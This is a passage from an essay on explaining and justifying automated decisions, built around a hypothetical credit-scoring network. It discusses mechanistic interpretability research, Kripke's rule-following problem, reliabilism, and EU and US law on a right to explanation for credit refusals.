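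Dan had to remember what he had said, notice that the letter contradicted it, and change what he said and did next as a result. SmartCredit can't do any of this. It keeps nothing from one application to the next and outputs only a score. Anyone who knows its design can see this without studying its activations.

It makes sense to test a language model's behaviour first. Researchers could show it the old bank's letter and see whether it retracts the claim about late payments and raises Lucie's score. They could then try a worthless objection, such as a letter about a different customer or a message saying only that Lucie is upset. If the model changes its answer every time, it is probably responding to the fact that someone objected rather than to the content of the objection.

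Looking inside is more useful when the model's words and its scoring might have different causes. The model might write that it no longer holds the late payments against Lucie but still give her a low score. Something else in her application could be lowering the score, or the late payments still could be. To find out, researchers could erase the information about late payments from the model's activations after it has processed the letter. If the score rises, the payments were probably still counting against her. Researchers could also look for a state that represents the records as mistaken, and reverse it. If the model then goes back to writing that the late payments should count against her and lowers her score, the same state affects both its words and its scoring.

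Models may not always be so consistent. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations, it answered that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. But the researchers created this conflict, and a model may be more consistent when nobody has altered its activations.

Suppose a model passes all these tests. If normative attitudes are dispositions, as Marchettoni suggested, the researchers have found everything the model could contribute to being a player, and the rest depends on how people treat it. Sambrotta would say they have found an excellent simulation. More experiments of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both philosophers could accept all the results.

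A failed test is easier to interpret. If the model's output agrees that Lucie never paid late, but the model still marks her down for late payment, the bank can't truthfully tell her that it has taken her letter into account.

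## From how a network works to whether its output is right

Suppose the model does take Lucie's letter into account, her new score is again 550, and the bank can truthfully tell her which considerations produced it. She may accept all of this and still ask whether 550 is right.

Going through the calculation again would only repeat the bank's explanation of the score. To justify her score, the bank has to show that it is correct by some standard, such as how likely she is to repay. The bank could compare the model's past scores with repayments, as the credit manager did for SmartCredit. That would be evidence that the scores are reliable, which can help justify hers, but it wouldn't explain any of them. It is less clear how an explanation could help justify a score, because wrong scores have explanations too.

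Some philosophers think that even the full list of a network's weights can explain its output. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher apply Carl Hempel's model, on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular circumstances. The weights serve as the laws and the input as the circumstances, and we deduce the output from them. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that this is a scientific explanation. He argues that laws are general, whereas a trained network's weights are a long list of particular facts about one artefact. (He also argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, but anyone who has the file can.) Whoever is right, the deduction doesn't show whether the output is correct. If a programming slip had given Lucie a 900, we could deduce the 900 from the weights in the same way.

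Cappelen and Dever touch on this problem in an imaginary dialogue with Alfred, an engineer who sees no use for philosophy in his work. Alfred types 58 + 67 into a pocket calculator, and it displays 125. He doesn't care whether the calculator is "really saying" anything, as long as it works correctly. But a calculator with a broken circuit obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. If it displays 115, an engineer can trace every current that led to that result, but she can't tell from the trace alone that it is a mistake. She also has to know that the calculator is supposed to add.

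### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a deeper version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, going by what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. He suggests that she meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

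Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, without claiming that she meant quus.

Kripke argues that pointing to an adding machine doesn't answer the sceptic. A real machine is finite, so some numbers are too large for it to handle. It can also break down, for example when a wire melts or a gear slips, and give an answer other than the sum. We call this a malfunction because we know what the designer wanted. But a designer with unusual aims might have intended the wire to melt, and then the machine would be working perfectly. So the machine's behaviour, including everything it would do in other circumstances, doesn't determine which function it ought to compute. If we appeal to the designer's intentions instead, the sceptic will ask what makes it true that the designer meant plus.

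Kripke's sceptic doubts that anybody ever means anything definite, but we can learn from him about networks without sharing that doubt. Most of us are confident that the designer meant the machine to add. If so, the standard for judging the machine comes from the designer, not from the circuits.

### Dispositions and purposes

The most direct reply to Kripke is that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum when asked. If that were right, the standard might be inside her, and perhaps inside a network too. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and if she regularly forgets to carry, this theory implies that she is correctly computing some other function on which 68 and 57 make 115. Finally, her dispositions only determine what she *will* say,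 but meaning plus has to determine what she *should* say.

Simon Blackburn defended the appeal to dispositions in 1984. A glass is fragile because of how it would break in countless situations that will never arise, so a finite thing can have unlimited dispositions. And someone who forgets to carry is usually disposed to withdraw her answer when she checks it. This is a good reply for people, though Kripke had anticipated something like it and answered that we can't specify the conditions under which she would get everything right without assuming that she is trying to add. Blackburn's reply helps less with SmartCredit, which never checks its answers and has no tendency to withdraw them.

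On teleological theories, the standard comes from what something is for. Ruth Millikan's example, from 1990, is the male hoverfly, which darts after passing females. How far he turns depends on how the female moves across his eye, and the turn puts him on course to intercept her. Many strange rules fit all the flights hoverflies have ever made. Millikan picks out the rule that explains how his ancestors caught their mates. By that standard, a hoverfly that turns the wrong way has made a mistake, even if he always turns that way.

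Training is a little like natural selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce the error. A teleologist can therefore say that a network is supposed to do whatever explains its success in training. This gives us a standard by which the network can make mistakes. But the standard comes from the network's history, so it doesn't undermine the insufficiency claim. It may also be the wrong standard. Suppose the assessors whose scores SmartCredit learned to match had marked down everyone from Lucie's street out of snobbery. By this standard, SmartCredit would be doing what it is supposed to do when it marked her down too.

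### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out one network's mechanism in unusual detail. The task was *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers used p = 113 and trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

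The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

Kripke's puzzle applies to this network almost literally. The training answers fit addition, but they fit equally well any function that agrees with addition on those 3,800 or so questions and differs elsewhere. For thousands of passes, the network's answers matched one of these other functions. We call its answers to the remaining questions wrong only because the researchers had addition in mind. The dispositionalist has one advantage here, because the network can receive only 113 different numbers. Its dispositions therefore cover every possible question, and a computer can check them all.

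Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number at an angle on a circle, by computing a cosine and a sine. It then uses the rules of trigonometry to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It does this at several *frequencies* k, which determine how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, which is approximately

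score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ⁄ p)

(The real network weights some frequencies a little more than others.) The candidate with the highest score becomes the output.

The method is easier to follow with small numbers. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
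|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

For c = 1, a + b − c is 7, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The other candidates all have the same three cosines as one another, in some order, and these add up to −½.

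Trained networks use only some of the available frequencies. This one relied on five of the 56 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these five counted equally, the right answer would always score 5, and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and its closest rival 0.998, so a tiny error could change the output.

The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the other frequencies, it improved slightly.

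If the network computes these scores, we can now prove that its answers are right. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime and k isn't a multiple of it, k(a + b − c) ⁄ 113 is a whole number only if 113 divides a + b − c. The only candidate c that meets this condition is the remainder of a + b, so the network gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried.

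The mechanism is an essential part of this proof, contrary to the irrelevance claim. But the proof also needs some arithmetic and the assumption that the network is supposed to add, and nobody could find either by studying the weights. If the researchers had wanted a version of quus, where the answer is 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, the same mechanism would answer nearly three quarters of the questions wrong.

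*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the network as moving during training from memorising to "principled understanding", in which it discovered the principle behind the facts it had been given. That reasonably describes the difference between a stored list and a method that works for new cases. But the researchers had generated those facts by adding, so it was already settled that they were facts about addition.

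### Turning a mechanism into a proof

The proof about modular addition begins with "if the network computes these scores", and the real network computes them only approximately. To close that gap, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs about the actual weights. Their theorems have the form

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

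where t is an input, M(t) is the network's output, l is the correct answer, f scores the output against it, and b is the guaranteed minimum. In their experiments, f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed accuracy.

They trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has only about 8,000 weights and a single *attention head*, a component that sets how much each number influences the output. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, and the network then copies the number that receives the most attention.

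The surest way to establish a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million lists. Knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts. For example, if a network of this design gets certain simpler lists right, containing at most three different numbers, then it must also get the more varied lists built from them right. Further shortcuts treat all the much smaller numbers in a list alike, because they receive so little attention. Wherever the researchers lacked an explanation of some part of the network, they had to assume that this part did the worst it could. The results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

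| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of how parts add up | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The proof that gives the best guarantee requires no understanding of the network, but knowing the mechanism allows a much shorter proof. A shorter proof isn't needed for 16.8 million lists, because a computer can check them all. Lucie's application, however, is a list of 100,000 integers, and no computer could check every possible application.

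Gross and colleagues also found that, even among proofs of equal length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, because a bad explanation leaves more to worst-case assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity. This would help narrow down the thousands of rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their toy networks, since it is harder for an explanation to satisfy a theorem about the weights than to pass a handful of experiments.

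Worst-case assumptions are also the main obstacle. Each unexplained part of a network might add only a tiny error, and in practice these errors largely cancel out. But a proof can't rely on this unless someone can explain why it happens. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately. They had to allow for a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

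Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition didn't explain how the network's 512 neurons turn their inputs into the required cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, for a variant of the network with p = 59. The network in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the total area is proportional to the cosine that the score needs. The estimate is off by only 3 to 5 per cent. But the quick proof guarantees only that it is off by less than 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, because the researchers couldn't show efficiently how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles offset each other.

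Later work has extended the method, but it is still far from working on a commercial language model. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied it to networks that learn operations like modular addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. People had been writing each proof by hand, and the 2026 paper shows how to build one automatically from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reads many layers at once. The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The resulting guarantee is meaningful for a single layer of neurons, but for the whole model the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

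Other researchers aim for narrower guarantees. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automatic solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program across a stated range of inputs, and to produce a counterexample if it doesn't. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a mechanism found on one input also operates on all sufficiently similar ones. The method has worked on an artificial network with up to four layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of a model's accuracy and verified circuits are both still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

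Even if someone overcame these obstacles, the theorem would still contain l, the correct answer. Nobody disputes what l is when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. For SmartCredit, l could be the score a human assessor gave, and a proof would then show that SmartCredit agrees with assessors. If l instead recorded whether the applicant repaid, the proof would need facts about people's finances for the next twenty-five years.

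### The stop-sign detector

Without a proof, we may still have good reason to rely on a network. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that we can do so without explaining the network or even deciding that its outputs mean anything. They call this "No-Content-Just-Evidence" and admit that it would have been a better position for Alfred than the ones they gave him.

Their example is StopSignDetector, a network that makes a red light blink when a car's camera photographs a stop sign. On the evidence view, the blinking is evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire. A driver who sees it can reasonably brake, even if the blinking isn't *about* stop signs.

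Cappelen and Dever doubt that we are entitled to call the detector reliable. Training has made it respond to some very complicated property of photographs, which they call S and which may have no name in any human language. Most of the training photographs of stop signs had S and most of the others lacked it, but Cappelen and Dever see no reason to expect this match to continue. They support their doubt with *adversarial* images, which someone has altered slightly to change a network's output. A few pieces of coloured tape on the sign may be enough, or changes to the pixels that people can't see. If the light stops blinking when S disappears but the sign is still there, the detector was tracking S rather than the sign.

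S is another form of quus, since it agrees with "stop sign" on the training cases and differs elsewhere. But the argument's standard of evidence is too high. Developers can test the detector on new photographs. If it made a mistake on one photograph in a thousand, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of classifying 3,000 randomly chosen new ones without an error. A detector that passes this test deserves some trust, whatever S is. Cappelen and Dever also say that we have no reason to expect a causal connection behind the match. Yet stop signs are red and octagonal because governments want them to be, and their shape and colour affect every photograph of them. It would be surprising if S had nothing to do with that shape and colour.

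Adversarial images do show that reliability depends on the circumstances. The test covers photographs like those the developers sampled. A vandal with a roll of tape doesn't choose at random where to put it, so the 3,000 successes are no evidence of how well the detector will work after he has used it. Much simpler instruments have the same limitation. For example, a bathroom scale is reliable on a hard floor but not on a thick carpet.

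Cappelen and Dever add that we can't correctly say an adversarial image makes the detector *misclassify* a sign unless the detector's outputs are about stop signs. The evidence view can instead call the output misleading evidence. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is misleading evidence of fire, even though the smoke isn't about anything. The standard for judging the detector's output comes from the driver, who wants to know about stop signs.

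They end by conjecturing that a satisfactory theory of reliability would be very close to a theory of content, so the two approaches would merge. That may be true if content is defined broadly. A tree's rings are reliable evidence of its age, and some philosophers say the rings represent it. But a forester can tell the tree's age by counting the rings without first deciding whether they represent it.

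### Reliability as a ground for belief

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend relying on opaque systems in medicine. They draw on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. People trusted their eyesight on these grounds long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's result without being able to follow how the system reached it, provided she has evidence that the system is reliable. That evidence can come from tests against known results, checks that small changes don't disrupt the system, its history of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts.

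In Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, a doctor photographs a mole with an app called SkinVision, which reports a 73 per cent chance that it is malignant. Suppose that biopsies have confirmed cancer in about 73 per cent of the moles that received this figure. The doctor then has a good reason to believe that this mole is probably malignant, and she would gain little by watching the app's calculations. Unlike the app, she also meets Sellars's requirement, because she knows that its reports are reliable. If an invisible adversarial change to the photograph turns 73 per cent into 4 per cent, the app has failed one of the checks that Durán and Jongsma list, and the doctor should trust it less.

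A standard difficulty for reliabilism is that every result belongs to many groups, and a system's reliability can vary between them. SkinVision's figures might be accurate overall but poor for patients with dark skin, if the records included few of them. SmartCredit might be reliable for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed. If Lucie is a self-employed woman of 29 who has just moved back from Lyon, there may be no past applicants similar enough to her to show how reliable her score is.

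Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor with a reliable diagnosis still has to decide whether to operate on a frail man of 90. Similarly, the bank may be entitled to believe that Lucie is a high risk without having shown that it may refuse her or settled what it owes her.

### What inspection adds to a track record

Inspecting the network might add very little for the doctor examining the mole. She can already judge whether its output is likely to be right from its track record, and she can do so better than from any account of its mechanism. Researchers might understand a network completely and find that it classifies moles poorly.

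Inspecting a network is more useful when its track record doesn't cover the case in question. The modular-addition network answered its training questions perfectly both before and after it learned to add, and its test results improved only once it had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that measurements of the network's internals show the adding mechanism growing gradually while test results were still poor. Researchers devised these measurements by studying the finished network and then applied them to earlier stages, so the measurements weren't a forecast. But researchers could then watch for the same mechanism in the next network of the kind.

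A mechanism can also show where to look for failures. The networks that Yip and colleagues studied combine two numbers by averaging their positions on the circle. When the two positions are nearly opposite each other, the average lies near the centre, where it hardly favours any answer over another. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor,

|cos(πk(a − b) ⁄ p)|

which is then close to zero. Someone who knew only that the network had answered a few hundred questions correctly would have no reason to worry about these pairs. Someone who knew about the averaging would test them first. In fact the network copes, and the researchers found out why. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second signal favours the right answer just where the main one fades.

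Nobody can yet use knowledge of a large model's mechanisms to guarantee that its output is right, so finding weak points to test may be the most that inspection can do for reliability. Testing them still requires knowing the right answers. The researchers could tell that the network got the difficult pairs right because they could do the sums themselves.

Credit scoring is harder, because the facts that make a score reliable can change. Suppose SmartCredit has predicted defaults well for ten years, and researchers discover that it relies largely on whether customers watch French films, which it treats as a sign that they will default. The bank then has a reason to doubt that the predictions will stay accurate, since a popular new streaming service could lead millions of people who pay on time to start watching French films. The bank will have to study its customers to find out whether this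 is happening.

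## What a person affected by a decision is owed

Lucie can object to the refusal even if the bank's study shows that SmartCredit still predicts defaults well. She wants a justification the bank can give to her, which is harder to provide than one that satisfies its directors.

Such a justification has to cite considerations she can understand, assess and contest, under standards that apply to her. She can't understand "13,483", and although she can understand "people like you often fail to repay", she can't assess it until the bank tells her which people it means. If the bank says she already owes €9,000, she can check the figure against her own statements and contest the reason, perhaps by pointing out that her employer is paying off two-thirds of the debt. If the bank's only defence is that refusing people like her raises its profits, she may understand and confirm this, but she has no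 reason to let the bank's profits settle how it may treat her.

The usual test of a justification is whether a reasonable person in the affected person's position could accept it, not whether she actually does. Lucie might reject a good justification because she badly wants the house, and another applicant might accept a bad one because the letter was polite.

Reuben Binns applies this test to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). He says that a decision-maker is accountable to someone if it owes her a justification and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. But the bank and Lucie may disagree about what is adequate. They might dispute whether a pattern in old records is enough evidence, or whether it's fair for a lender to count something she can't change. The bank's accountability would be a formality if its own standards always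 settled such disputes, but always using Lucie's standards would let any applicant veto any refusal.

Binns's solution is *public reason*, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. It requires people to justify rules that bind everybody with principles that all reasonable people can share, whatever their religion or private morality. A bank could appeal to equal treatment or to the danger of lending people more than they can repay, but not to its founder's conviction that debt is a sin.

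This excludes some justifications but leaves many disputes open. Reasonable people disagree about whether insurers should charge drivers more for living in an area with many accidents. A theory about the laws of a state also may not apply to a private bank, since Lucie can try another bank. That objection is weaker if every bank in the country buys its scores from the same company.

### Knowing a rule and defending it

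Even a rule that everyone understands may be indefensible. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't understand the rules by which it decides. It is *nonintuitive* if they understand the rules but can't see why the facts in them should matter. If SmartCredit did nothing except take 150 points from anyone who follows three fans of French film, its rule would be easy to understand. Lucie would know exactly why she had lost the points, but not why following those fans should count against her.

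Selbst and Barocas think people often ask for an explanation to judge whether the basis of a decision is defensible. People then rely on intuition to judge the rule they are given. When a bank lists "late payments" as a reason, most of us supply the rest of the argument ourselves and feel satisfied. But intuition can lead us to reject an odd factor that predicts well or accept a familiar one that is objectionable. "Short time in current job", for example, sounds sensible but penalises people who stopped work to look after a child.

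They therefore want developers to document how and why they built a model as they did, as well as the rules it follows. Researchers could study SmartCredit's weights for years without learning why its developers trained it on human assessors' scores instead of repayments, or whether anyone objected.

### The debt and the postcode

Suppose that the bank lends to applicants who score at least 600, and that its letter to Lucie says her existing debt of €9,000 was decisive. To be fair to people from poor areas, the bank removes addresses before SmartCredit sees an application. SmartCredit has nevertheless learned to work out where people live from the shops in which they use their cards. Researchers find the patterns of activation that carry this information and the ones that carry information about debt. They check that no copies survive elsewhere, then rerun her application with each kind of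 information erased:

| What the researchers erase | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 550 | refusal |
| Her debt | 555 | refusal |
| Her postcode | 635 | mortgage |
| Both | 640 | mortgage |

The debt lowered her score by 5 points and the postcode lowered it by 85. Erasing the debt adds only 5 points in the last row too, so the postcode wasn't masking a larger effect of the debt. The bank would have given her the mortgage if only the postcode had been erased, but not if only the debt had been.

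The bank's letter implied that people who owe as much as Lucie often default, so a lender may fairly turn them down, and that the bank turned her down for this reason. The experiment doesn't show whether people with such debts often default, but it refutes the claim about why the bank refused her, so the letter's justification fails.

The bank might now say that €9,000 of debt would have been a good enough reason anyway. But the score of 635 suggests that the bank has been lending to people with the same debt who live elsewhere, and it can check its records to confirm whether it has. If so, the bank has to explain why that debt disqualifies Lucie but not them.

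None of this supplies a new justification. Very different histories could have produced the loss of 85 points. A factory near Lucie's flat may have closed, so that many of her neighbours lost their jobs and stopped paying their mortgages. Or her neighbours may repay as reliably as anyone, but the assessors may have disliked the area because many immigrants live there. Or the bank may have charged people in the area higher interest for years, which made them more likely to default. Erasing the postcode would add 85 points in each case.

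Even if the factory explains everything, the bank still needs to say why it should count the risk from other people in Lucie's street against her. She works from home for a firm in another city, so the factory's closure didn't affect her income.

SmartCredit can't justify its rule. The bank's managers chose the cases it learned from, the cutoff of 600 and the wording of the letter, so they have to defend the rule with evidence about repayments and an argument that it is fair to judge people by where they live, or change it. Correcting the letter to say "your postcode" would make the explanation true, but it wouldn't get Lucie a mortgage or justify refusing her one.

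### What European law requires

The closest real case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, relying on an automated assessment that rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company. But when CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

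The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right when it scored a woman identified as CK, and a second court had to decide what the company must do to comply. An expert recommended that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also recommended that it disclose a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

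The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't satisfy this right, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The bank didn't meet this standard when it took Lucie through SmartCredit's calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

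The right is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be true. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual assessment and why that assessment differed from the score it had reported. By the same reasoning, a bank that attributes its decision to a debt when a postcode was decisive hasn't described the principles it applied.

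But the judgment doesn't give CK everything she would need to check whether the company is telling the truth. The Austrian court had worried that companies could provide incorrect information, and asked whether the customer must receive enough to verify it. The Court's answer doesn't include that requirement. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An outsider can then at least examine the evidence. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

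Telling people how different data would have changed a decision also has a limit. If the bank tells Lucie, "With another postcode you would have scored 635," she knows what to complain about, and a court could use the statement. But she still doesn't know whether the bank is allowed to count postcodes. For that she needs other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation, in Article 86. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but this one also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. These include evaluating people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's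 *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, doesn't postpone it. But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no applicable rule makes its credit scorer high-risk until then, and that nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before that date.

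Under the European Union's amended AI Act, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installed SmartCredit in 2025 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe Lucie an explanation under the AI Act, though it would still owe her one under the GDPR.

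### What American lenders must disclose

The United States has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B is close to the constraint claim. The reasons a lender gives must be factors that it actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that they couldn't excuse themselves from this duty by saying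 that their algorithms were too complex. The agency can withdraw that guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

Yet under the commentary, a lender also needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So the letter about Lucie's debt would break the rule, while a letter listing only "location of residence" could satisfy it. Selbst and Barocas describe this gap, in which the applicant learns what lowered her score but the notice doesn't have to justify counting it against her.

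Lenders also have to choose how to identify the principal reason. The commentary lets them look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just qualified or for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives a man 40 points for his debts and 10 for how long he has lived at his address. People who just qualified average 60 and 40, so his principal reason would be his address, where he is 30 points behind, compared with 20 for debts. All applicants average 70 and 35, so by that measure it would be his debts, where he is 30 points behind, compared with 25 for address. A lender that listed several reasons would probably mention both. But if it gave only one, that reason would depend on which average it used, even though he was scored in the same way.

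### The case for requiring explanations

Laws like these presuppose that people are entitled to explanations, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. Some, such as Durán and Jongsma writing about medicine, think accuracy is enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that even someone who cares only about good outcomes should usually want explanations, because people have to work with a system's output.

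In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked without AI advice were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by a system that was right 86 per cent of the time were themselves right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system put in less effort.

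These experiments show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would fix this. Buijsman concedes that lists of important features and statements about what would have changed the result have made little difference in most tests. He blames the quality of those explanations, since people who received them were no better at predicting the system's outputs. In a few studies, explanations tailored to the task did reduce overreliance, which is encouraging but weak support for a general requirement.

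His argument about contesting decisions is stronger. Lucie might agree with every fact in her file and object only to how the bank weighed them. Statistics about SmartCredit's overall accuracy won't help her contest the decision on those grounds, because she has to know the reasoning she is objecting to.

Other arguments don't depend on outcomes. As Buijsman recounts, Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules to pursue their goals within it, and they need to know how it applied those rules so they can hold it to account afterwards. If Lucie learns that her debt lowers her score by only 5 points, she won't spend two years paying it off in the hope of getting a mortgage. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those who hold it explain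 how they use it, even if they use it well.

Buijsman thinks institutions can use opaque systems as long as they can explain the *decision*, which they can do without explaining the system if they give it the right role. He describes a health insurer whose software pays claims automatically when they score high enough. An employee examines the remaining claims without the software's help, so a person can always explain a rejection. In a similar arrangement for sepsis, the system suggests which tests to run next, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results.

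A bank could copy the insurer, but this wouldn't make the postcode harmless. Suppose SmartCredit approves most applicants automatically and sends the rest to Dan, who refuses a third of the people he sees. If it sends him 20 per cent of applicants from most areas and 90 per cent of those from Lucie's postcode, the bank refuses about 7 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. Dan can give an honest reason for every refusal, and none involves a postcode. But Lucie could fairly ask why her application went to Dan when so many others were never at risk of refusal. To answer her, the bank would have to explain what SmartCredit did.

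### Doubts about a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to an explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for algorithmic decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy.

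Each charge fits some cases. An Arkansas woman lost a job at the Red Cross because a data company had attributed to her the criminal record of another woman with the same name and birthday. She needed to see the record and correct it, and didn't need to know how anyone had weighed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise distinguishes people's right of access to their data, which lets them check its accuracy, from their right to learn the logic of a decision.

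Examining the postcode's effect might also be a job for somebody other than Lucie. A regulator that compared refusals across the city could discover that SmartCredit marks down a whole neighbourhood, and could then protect everyone who lives there, including those who would never think to ask for an explanation. Maya Krishnan made a similar argument in 2020, that the pattern of a system's results is enough to reveal bias. This seems to me the best case against relying on individual rights, since people who have just been refused a mortgage are busy and mostly have no training in statistics.

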